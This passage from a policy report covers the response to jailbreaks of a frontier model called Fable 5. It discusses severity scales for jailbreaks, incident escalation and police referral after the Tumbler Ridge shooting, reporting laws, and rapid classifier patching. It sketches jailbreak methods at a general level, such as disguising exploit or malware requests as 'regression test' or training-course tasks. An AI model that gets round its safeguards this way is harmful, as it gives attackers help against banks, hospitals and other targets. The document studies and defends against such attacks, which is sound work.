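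The government's best answer is that the trick might also have worked for more dangerous tasks than the one in the report. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they had not passed the bar that Mythos set. On this view, it doesn't matter that Haiku could do the task in the report, because Fable 5 had Mythos-level ability behind its safeguards and someone had just found a gap in them.

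Amazon's experiment doesn't show whether the method could release Mythos-level ability, because the researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted, which weaker models could also find. To find out, someone would have to give Fable 5 software containing flaws that only Mythos can find, ask it to "fix this code", and see whether it found them. If officials have run this test, they haven't made the result public. Anthropic stated that the reported technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this is a claim about what the report contained.

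Moussouris thought any repair would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of attempts but somewhat hinders ordinary coding, as she had predicted. During the two weeks it took to build the classifier, the company could perhaps have taken a narrower measure than suspension, either sending every request involving code security to a weaker model or limiting Fable 5 to customers whose identity it had checked. Nobody who described the talks to reporters mentioned either option. If Anthropic refused to change anything that Friday, as Sacks alleged, the government had fewer alternatives to suspension.

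Still, the order didn't suit the problem well. A jailbreak works for anyone, whereas export controls divide users by nationality. Taken literally, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while denying it to a Canadian hospital. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to take Mythos 5 from those partners. Concern about who had access to Mythos 5 would be a reason, and would also explain why that model came back first, to a list of organisations the government had approved. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for technology ending up with the wrong people, when he withdrew the controls.

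The harms of the shutdown are easier to describe than the benefits. It withdrew what was, by Anthropic's account, a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Security staff lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while attackers who used other models could carry on as before. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5, but three days of public access had left little time for any to appear. A defender of the order could argue that even a small chance of a successful attack on banks or power grids outweighs weeks of inconvenience, because the attack would be so destructive, but this argument holds only if the shutdown made such an attack less likely. It could hardly have done so if the same help was available from Haiku.

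The argument for withdrawal therefore depends mostly on whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. Judging by the public evidence, it did not, though the government may have better evidence than it has released. A pause of a day or two while someone ran the missing test would have been much easier to defend than an order with no stated technical basis and no end date.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

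After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, the common standard it thought the industry lacked. It developed the scale with its Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

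- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
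- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.

Two of these axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in prompting AI models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting could produce something that would impress a professional hacker, while one that works on the first try might produce something only a beginner would want. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a technique yields 50 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert's judgement to identify those three.

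The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (a common attack on databases) taken from ordinary tutorials is CJS-0.

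Assessors may raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a narrow technique has produced one very dangerous output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to block the technique; or the technique could become more dangerous when combined with other unrepaired weaknesses.

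The floor protects against a developer that scores a finding honestly and then downplays the result, but not against one that scores it low at the outset. Capability gain is a judgement, often a contestable one, and a developer that puts it at zero never goes on to score the other axes. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding, existing models offered the same help, so the capability gain was zero and the level was CJS-0. An official who thought the method might reach Mythos-level ability would have scored the gain differently. With the scale, the two sides would have seen exactly where they differed, but they would still have needed the missing test to resolve the disagreement.

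Adding up the scores can also give a higher total to a technique that helps attackers only slightly but is broad, easy and public than to one that helps them a great deal but is narrow, difficult and secret. Assessors can correct the second result by raising the level, but they have no way to correct the first.

### How the same output can change level

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, logging software used by an enormous number of other programs. Its disclosure in December 2021 set off a worldwide rush to install fixes. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds this flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, because it would have given an attacker a way into a vast number of systems that nobody knew to defend. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so exactly the same output would provide zero capability gain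 and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

A severity level therefore needs a date, because a finding that deserves an urgent response in March may not deserve one in September if a free model with the same ability has come out in between. A developer therefore has to rescore its open findings as other companies release models. Anthropic uses a similar test to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It aims to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and prefers to let it find the rest.

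Comparing a model with its rivals can miss a rise in overall danger when the whole industry is moving quickly. If several developers release models that all help with the same kind of attack, each can point to the others and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers as a group are better off than before. The comparison can show whether withdrawing one model would deprive attackers of anything, but not whether the general level of danger has become too high.

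0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, takes nearly the opposite approach. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Up to four points depend on how many developers and models the technique affects, and the other six depend on how well it adapts to different subjects and how dangerous its output is. A technique that works on every company's models is therefore rated more severe, because many companies have something to repair. Both scores can be right, since 0DIN measures how widely a technique works, while Anthropic assesses what an attacker gains from using it on one model.

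### One finding on two scales

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one field, or prompts across several fields. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, from material available elsewhere to severe harms otherwise out of reach. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

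Suppose a researcher privately tells a developer about a new jailbreak. If a user pastes in the software from a common make of office router and asks for a "regression test", the model writes a working exploit. The jailbreak works for several types of flaw, but only on this make of router. It succeeds by the second attempt and within a single exchange, but fails when the model works unattended on a longer task. No other public model or tool can do the same, and the jailbreak would save an expert several days. Here is a rough scoring on both schemes.

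| Fact about the finding | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS's axes |
|---|---|---|
| Saves an expert days, and nothing else public can do it | Capability gain: high | Unlocks: high |
| Several types of flaw, one make of router | Breadth: low to middling | Universality: middling |
| Works by the second attempt, but only in a single exchange | Ease of weaponisation: high | Depth: low |
| Only the researcher knows the method | Discoverability: 0 | Diffusion: low |

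The schemes agree except in the third row, where they measure different aspects of the same finding. Anthropic's axis measures the attacker's effort, while CNAS's measures how much work the jailbroken model can do by itself. Here the attacker needed only two attempts, but the model stops after a single answer. Both measures matter, particularly now that attackers use AI to run long operations with little supervision. An assessor using Anthropic's scale would have to cover the model's capacity for sustained work under another heading, or treat it as a reason to raise the final level.

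If the researcher posts the prompt online, discoverability and diffusion both get the highest score, and the finding becomes urgent under both schemes. If a rival company instead releases a free model that writes the same exploits without a jailbreak, the finding drops to CJS-0 at once under Anthropic's rule. On CNAS's axes, only the unlocks score falls. CNAS offers no formula for combining the four scores, so an official would have to decide what the new combination means. That leaves more room for good judgement, but also for the kind of unexplained decision CNAS wanted to prevent.

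The schemes also have different purposes. Anthropic's covers only cybersecurity, and the developer would normally do the scoring. CNAS's covers any subject, including biological and chemical weapons, and would be part of a standing government process run by CAISI and the NSA. The two bodies would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other developers' models before judging it, which would have tested Anthropic's claim about weaker models in June. The government would then match its response to the result. It could require a patch, limit access to people with a verified identity, or cut off the public. For serious findings, CNAS also proposes helping the likely targets strengthen their defences.

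### Objections to the scale and its adoption

Software security has used scores like these for decades, with mixed results. Anthropic's proposal borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government used CVSS ratings for years to decide which flaws agencies had to repair first. The government eventually dropped the practice because a CVSS score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory and does not account for whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine is reachable. One study found that using CVSS scores alone to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random.

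Anthropic's four axes have some of the same gaps. None of them measures whether someone is already using the jailbreak, although Anthropic gives active use in an attack on banks or power grids as an example of the most severe class, for which it promises to begin countermeasures immediately. The axes also leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken model that controls a company's live systems. The same technique could receive the same CJS level in both cases but cause very different damage. The developer often can't know how its customers have connected the model, so customers would have to assess this themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

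It also matters who owns the scale, because companies have a reason to grade weaknesses in their own products leniently, and a government that wants a model offline has a reason to grade harshly. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. The founding members of AIVSS include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the NSA, as well as Resilient Cyber's author, who discloses the interest. AIVSS had reached only version 0.8 at the time.

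In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the CJS scale as an early draft. No later version seems to have appeared, and no other developer or government appears to have adopted it, including the companies that helped write it.

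## Escalation inside and outside the company

A severity rating only helps if it reaches someone who can act on it. Escalation means passing an incident to people with more authority, first inside the company and then, in some cases, to the police, a regulator or other governments. They usually know less about the system than the staff who found the problem, so they depend on what those staff tell them and when.

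### Who does what during an incident

Before an incident, a developer has to decide who declares it, who leads the response, who keeps the record, and who is allowed to restrict the product without waiting for executives.

Kumakaw's slides, from May 2026, divide the work of Google's trust and safety team into four functions: coordinate, communicate, control and connect. One person could cover several of them in a small incident. The work includes assembling the response teams and acting as "single-threaded owner", meaning the person who has this one problem and no other. It also includes setting priorities according to the risks, speeding up work that has fallen behind, notifying executives, and keeping a single live document that everyone treats as the true account of events. Connecting involves noticing, for example, that a trick for undressing people in one image tool also works in another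 team's video tool.

The slides include notifying executives but leave two of the four questions open: who may declare an incident, and whether the leader may restrict a product before the executives reply. A company given a 90-minute ultimatum, as Anthropic reportedly was over Fable 5, has no time to settle these questions.

Published safety frameworks are not much clearer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mainly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest on escalation procedures, at 75%, partly because it commits to regular safety drills. Anthropic, xAI and the Emirati company G42 scored 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less.

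The same companies had thought harder about releasing models. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for their rules on whether a model may go ahead, including who decides. But for serious steps such as a pause, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Under xAI's framework, for example, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". An outsider can't predict from this what xAI would do, and an employee on duty at night might not be able to either.

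The study graded what companies had published, not what they do, so a low score doesn't prove that a company responds slowly. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both scored poorly, although Google has a team for this work and Microsoft's AI incident team acted early in the celebrity-image case. In self-reported answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI described response leads, on-call rotas and thresholds for escalation. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a written threshold for starting an emergency response.

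Someone other than the leader should keep the record. The leader has little time to take notes during an incident, and may later want the decisions to look good. The record should show who learned each fact and when, because legal deadlines run from those moments.

Authority to restrict the product could reasonably depend on how many people a step affects and how easily the company can undo it. The engineer on call could ban an account, revoke a key or tighten a classifier at any hour. The incident leader could switch off one feature. An executive would have to approve withdrawing a model from everyone, but the plan should set a time after which the incident leader may act if no executive answers. Junior staff would sometimes cut off an innocent customer, so someone senior would have to review each restriction the next day.

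Telling people outside the company is a separate decision, and a harder one to delegate. Nobody can take back a report to the police.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then shot herself (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

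OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter of 26 February from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025 an automated system detected the user's account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning".

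O'Leary did not mention any disagreement inside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some recommended telling the police, and that OpenAI's leadership overruled them. Edelson, a law firm pressing the company over the case, quotes the policy in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

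The ban achieved little because the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users had missed. OpenAI discovered that account after the authorities released her name, and gave it to the police. GIFCT's framework could not have helped either, since it starts only once an attack has happened. GIFCT issued an Incident Advisory for Tumbler Ridge on 11 February.

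By the time of the letter, OpenAI had changed its referral criteria with advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers could now refer a user who had not stated a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She dated the specialists' involvement to "several months ago", but did not say whether OpenAI had applied the revised criteria to accounts it had already banned. Any developer that loosens its criteria would benefit from rechecking recently banned accounts against them.

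OpenAI also promised Canadian ministers a direct point of contact for the police, better detection of banned users who return, periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems, and referrals to local helplines. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

Canadian authorities have mostly sought information from OpenAI and tried to hold it liable. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and how its applications had interacted with the attacker. The commissioner's office says OpenAI did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the material in September. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order. The provincial government has sued the company in California, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to hand over the attacker's chat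 history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). She has also asked the federal government to make AI accountable under the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

The federal government's main proposal is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers chatbots. As published by the Parliament of Canada, the bill would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The test is whether content gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk, imminent or not, that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

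These would be guidelines, not a duty. But chatbot companies would have to tell the Commission what criteria they use for notifying the police, "if any", and how many notifications they made. They would also have to make the chatbot break off the conversation at once when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company has changed its rules since the shooting, but the Canadian bill has not become law. On 5 December 2026 it was still in committee with one day of testimony left, and members were due to take up amendments in the new year (howardalaw, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*).

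### How low should the threshold for telling the police be?

One argument for referring users to the police at a lower threshold is that a reviewer sees only the conversation. The police may know that the user owns guns or has threatened a classmate, so a worrying but vague chat can give them the information they were missing. People planning violence also have no particular reason to tell a chatbot the date. And a company that has found an account alarming enough to close has already done most of the work a referral requires.

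An unnecessary police visit is unpleasant and occasionally dangerous, while a missed attacker may kill many people. But a lower threshold for alerting the police would lead to a great many visits, so comparing one visit with one attack understates the harm of lowering it.

Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users and one in 100,000 writes something suspicious. That makes 7,000 people a week. If the company reports them all and one in 500 intends to attack someone, the police will visit 499 harmless people for each dangerous one. Many of those visited would be novelists, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts. These rates are invented, but police officers reviewing reports face the same base-rate problem as classifiers, and mistakes at this stage do more harm. Officers who receive thousands of weak reports may also give less attention to the strong ones.

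OpenAI has made a version of the over-policing objection itself. According to Edelson, the company told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. The argument has some force, though it sounds self-serving from a company defending a decision not to call the police. Armed officers are a poor first response to someone in a mental health crisis, and groups the police already watch closely would probably receive more than their share of mistaken visits. Bill C-34 would require the Commission to consider equality and privacy rights when it writes its guidelines.

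The privacy objection to reporting users to the police concerns those who pose no threat. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, including violent thoughts they don't intend to act on. If they expect a visit from the police, some will stop asking for help and others will switch to a model on their own computer, where no reviewer will see their conversations. Therapists face a similar conflict, and many jurisdictions allow or require them to break confidentiality when a patient threatens someone. But a reviewer at an AI company knows far less about the user than a therapist knows about a patient, and may have only a few pages of text to judge from.

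The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague obligations, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, will push companies to monitor conversations and disclose them to the police. It is right about monitoring, since a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses violent intent unless some system checks for it. It is less convincing about disclosure, because the bill's duties for chatbot companies do not include notifying the police, although a cautious company might treat a guideline as a rule.

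OpenAI's old policy required a threat to be both credible and imminent, though much of the argument treats the threshold as a single standard. Requiring imminence makes sense for an emergency call, when officers must leave at once, but works badly for a person who may spend months moving towards an attack. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. Dropping imminence while still requiring credible evidence would catch more such people without reporting everyone who writes something dark. A standard of "reasonable grounds to suspect" would loosen both conditions.

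A referral might not have prevented the attack. The police would have needed grounds to act, and would have had to keep paying attention for months. Bill C-34 would produce a count of notifications, but the count wouldn't distinguish useful warnings from false ones. To learn whether referrals work, the police would have to report how many led them to a real danger.

### When the law requires a report to government

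Three sets of rules aimed at the most advanced models are in force or about to be. California's SB 53 requires incident reports to go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's RAISE Act requires them to go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days.

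| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Catastrophic harm; theft of weights or loss of control that hurts someone; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same, after amendments | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
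| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In operation for companies that signed; the EU has been able to enforce the underlying duty since 2 August 2026 |

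California counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that this excludes moderately severe incidents, such as a breach that affects 10,000 people. They also found that only the deception clause applies before anyone has been harmed. A developer whose model gave someone usable help with a biological weapon would therefore have no duty to report it until there were casualties.

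The EU's definitions set a much lower threshold, covering even a single death, but they too generally require harm to have occurred. Some are also hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues note that before a developer can report a violation of fundamental rights, it has to work out which obligations exist and what a breach would look like in its own data.

A hypothetical case shows how widely the rules differ. A user jailbreaks a model and directs it step by step through a ransomware attack on a hospital company with sites in Los Angeles, Albany and Lyon. On Saturday 5 December 2026, the hospitals lose access to their records. Ambulances go to other hospitals, and a patient in Lyon dies on the way. The attack causes $40 million in damage. On Monday 7 December, the developer matches the attack to an account in its logs.

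In California the developer doesn't have to report the attack. One death and $40 million are far below the thresholds, nobody stole the weights, and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. SB 53 also counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here a person gave the orders. In New York the developer has no duty to report because the act isn't yet in force. If the same attack happened in January, the developer probably still wouldn't have to report it, because the two laws' definitions are so similar.

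The EU code requires the developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so the first report is due on Saturday 12 December. For a death, the limit is ten days, which would be 17 December. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospitals' operation, the report would be due on Wednesday 9 December. The first report can leave out the root cause. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the developer then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

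Now suppose the model ran the attack by itself and 60 patients were seriously injured. California's 15-day deadline would fall on 22 December, or its 24-hour deadline on 8 December if patients were still in danger. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 10 December, had the act been in force. But if the same jailbreak had been used in 60 separate attacks that each injured one person, California might again require nothing. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the EU's rules for banks, which require a firm to add together related computer incidents with the same root cause.

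All three deadlines run from when the developer learns something, so a company that investigates slowly can report late without missing the deadline. The code limits this by including cases where the developer suspects its model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood". A regulator would need the company's internal record, with times and names, to check when that suspicion arose. The companies had published little about how they would comply. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no serious-incident reporting framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

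Chinese rules from 2023 are broader in that they have no 50-casualty threshold for reporting. They require generative AI providers to remove unlawful content and to report both the incident and the user's misuse to the authorities. However, the rules mainly address unlawful content, and the Institute noted that they have no direct connection to catastrophic risks.

### What Anthropic has promised to report

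Neither American law would have required Anthropic to report the Fable 5 bypass, since nobody had been harmed. On 30 June 2026, as the government lifted its controls, Anthropic made promises that cover this gap. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts", and share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them independently. It will also give the government its threat reports before publication, and take part in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that a presidential order had set up earlier that month.

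These promises apply earlier than the statutes do, because a jailbreak can be significant before anyone uses it. They are also much looser, because Anthropic decides what is significant, set no deadline, and used "quickly" to describe the whole sequence of investigating, triaging and notifying. Anthropic could easily add a deadline for a first, incomplete notice. In June the government heard about the Amazon finding from Amazon's chief executive, and a short message from Anthropic with its own assessment might have given officials something to compare with his warning. The commitments also name only the US government, although people use the model worldwide.

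Earlier commitments by other companies focus more on a model's capabilities than on how people are using it. Google DeepMind, for example, "aims" to inform authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI or Meta.

### When an incident needs an international response

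An attack like the one on the invented hospitals involves at least two countries from the start. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when governments need to coordinate. An assessor works through them in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" (the incident requires international coordination), "alert" (other countries need information or support), or "discard" (no international response is necessary).

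1. AI must have been a cause of the incident.
2. The incident must not fall in an area that existing rules exclude, such as military use.
3. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control leads to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. If earlier incidents within a set period had the same root cause, the assessor judges them together.
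5. The harm must belong to a recognised category and reach at least the fourth of five severity levels.
6. The assessor asks whether containing the incident requires countries to work together.
7. The assessor asks whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. A near miss can lead to an alert if it reveals a weakness that other systems or countries share.

The third criterion is based on the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. It corrects the weakness the researchers found in SB 53. The fourth criterion corrects the failure to add up related incidents.

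The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents and rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The espionage campaign that used Claude Code triggered immediate escalation. The fourth criterion led the researchers to escalate, as a group, the sexualised images that users of xAI's Grok made without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. One such image alone might rate only two or three for severity.

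The criteria worked less well for harm with no definite start or end, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on vulnerable users. Such harm is always present and always international, so a strict assessor would escalate it permanently, which would be useless. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which tolerate a normal level of fraud and act when losses rise above it. Developers would have to agree on what to count and publish the figures continuously, but so far they have released only occasional snapshots. The test was also small, and the people who designed the criteria chose the incidents and judged them.

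Tumbler Ridge was one of the three cases rated "discard". The researchers treated ChatGPT as a way the attacker might have been caught, not as a cause of the attack. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is examining, among other things, whether the chatbot's responses could have influenced behaviour. If evidence showed that they did, the case would pass the first criterion, but other governments would still have little to contain, because the attack took place in one town and the lone attacker is dead. Those governments might still want to know that a developer had banned an attacker's account and told nobody, because the company's reviewers make the same decision about users in their countries.

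## Repairing safeguards while the model stays available

A patch blocks newly found misuse while the model stays available. Withdrawing the model would also stop the misuse, but everyone else would lose access too. Developers often patch a classifier because they can retrain one in hours, while changing the main model takes much longer.

### From a few examples to a patch

Suppose staff find three conversations in which a model wrote malware because the users had presented their requests as exercises for a training course. The next user will word the request differently, so the staff ask another AI model to write hundreds of variations for training a classifier. Some use the same disguise for other harmful requests, and some change the disguise slightly. The staff also add harmless requests that look similar, such as a teacher's request for real exercises, so that the classifier doesn't learn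 to block every request that mentions a training course.

They then retrain the classifier and test it on attacks it hasn't seen, on older attacks it used to catch, and on harmless traffic. If the results are good enough, they release the new version, keep the old one in case they need it, and watch the logs for attackers who have changed their method.

In the meantime, a developer can use a cruder measure such as Anthropic's response steering, which adds instructions to the system prompt when a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. This needs no retraining, but it works only if the classifier detects the attempt and the model follows the added instructions.

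### The 2024 experiment

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach as an alternative to seeking an unbreakable defence. Attackers had publicly defeated even the best new defences within hours of their release.

The researchers tried six families of attack on GPT-4o and two smaller models, one from Meta and one from Mistral. The attacks ranged from writing a request in code to building up to it over several messages. A classifier checked each prompt before it reached the model. The researchers gave the defence a few successful attacks from each family and had a language model write 1,000 variations per family. They then measured how often new attacks succeeded, using harmful requests that were not in the examples.

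They compared five ways of using the variations. They wrote text-matching rules, fine-tuned the classifier by training it further on the new examples, and trained a much simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The other two methods involved no training. One showed the classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it checked a prompt, and the other added a protective instruction to the end of the user's prompt.

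Fine-tuning worked best. After one example from each family of attacks, it cut the success rate of attacks in those families more than 240-fold. It also cut the success rate more than 15-fold for modified versions that the defence had never seen, such as the same trick with a different code. The text-matching rules did well against the original attacks but much worse against the modified ones.

Fine-tuning the classifier on more variations made attacks much less likely to succeed. When the researchers fine-tuned it on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they added the full set of variations. Using a more capable model to write the variations also helped, though less consistently.

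The experiment assumes that the developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards, even if it couldn't stop the answer at the time. The researchers used an automated judge for this. A real developer that never notices the first successful attacks has no examples to build a patch from.

Peng and colleagues also recognised that a patch comes too late if a single answer can directly cause serious harm. Patching is more useful when an attacker needs a long series of answers, or when people try a jailbreak on trivial requests before using it for dangerous ones. The researchers didn't test the defence against attackers who know how it adapts and plan around that.

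### What later tests found

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the method on about 16,000 prompts from people the company had invited to break its safeguards. Anthropic divided the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 190 on average to succeed instead of nine, which gives the developer many more chances to notice the attacker. This test is more realistic than the 2024 one, although the later half probably contained many of the same tricks as the earlier half.

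The patch hurt biologists more, raising false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably correct this by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

Peng and colleagues found only a small rise in refusals after fine-tuning, but they measured it on ordinary chatbot conversations and took their harmless training examples from the same collection. A patch against biological weapons barely affects people who ask for recipes but can make the model useless to a virologist, and an average over all users would hide this.

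*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes harmless near-misses in every patch. The system belongs to Sangfor, a Chinese company whose filter screens the traffic of its customers' AI models. Sangfor's staff confirm a new weakness and supply at least 30 examples. Software then writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. When the filter has missed a whole subject, such as gambling, all the harmless examples also concern that subject, so the filter has to learn to distinguish helping someone gamble from discouraging it, rather than just recognise the topic.

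The system releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier threat. The score falls when the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. If a version falls short, the system trains it further or writes new examples, and after a second failure it hands the problem to staff. It trains every version from the same starting model, so Sangfor can discard a bad version without carrying its faults forward.

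A patch took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models that write the examples had too little training data. In a test, one patch cut the share of harmless role-play requests that the filter blocked from two-thirds to less than 2%, and the filter still caught more than 97% of the harmful ones. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor. The system handles only single exchanges, so the results don't cover attacks spread over a long conversation.

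A jailbreak classifier misses more attacks over time if nobody updates it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a month of jailbreaks from 2023, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. When they retrained a classifier every week on its own judgements, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks and flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

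Retraining of this kind works only while attacks change gradually. If a classifier labels a completely new attack harmless, it will then learn from its own mistake. For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second tool that separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and combines it with other requests known to be harmful. If the model starts answering those, the jailbreak works. The tool found some attacks that the retrained classifier had missed, but it made more errors overall, so the researchers suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to retrain classifiers automatically.

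Another approach is to look for prompts unlike anything in the training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that such a system learned to block new jailbreaks completely within a median of two updates. When Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation about territorial claims, it never adapted, because the requests looked like ordinary traffic. Sangfor usually learned of such gaps from its customers.

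Developers have also become better at detecting successful misuse, which the 2024 experiment assumed they could do. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude to judge the safety of a conversation after each answer. On Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent. Since June 2026 it has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and Anthropic has used it to improve its other classifiers. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both miss. A model fooled by a cover story while answering might also be fooled when it judges the conversation.

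### How the safety margin works

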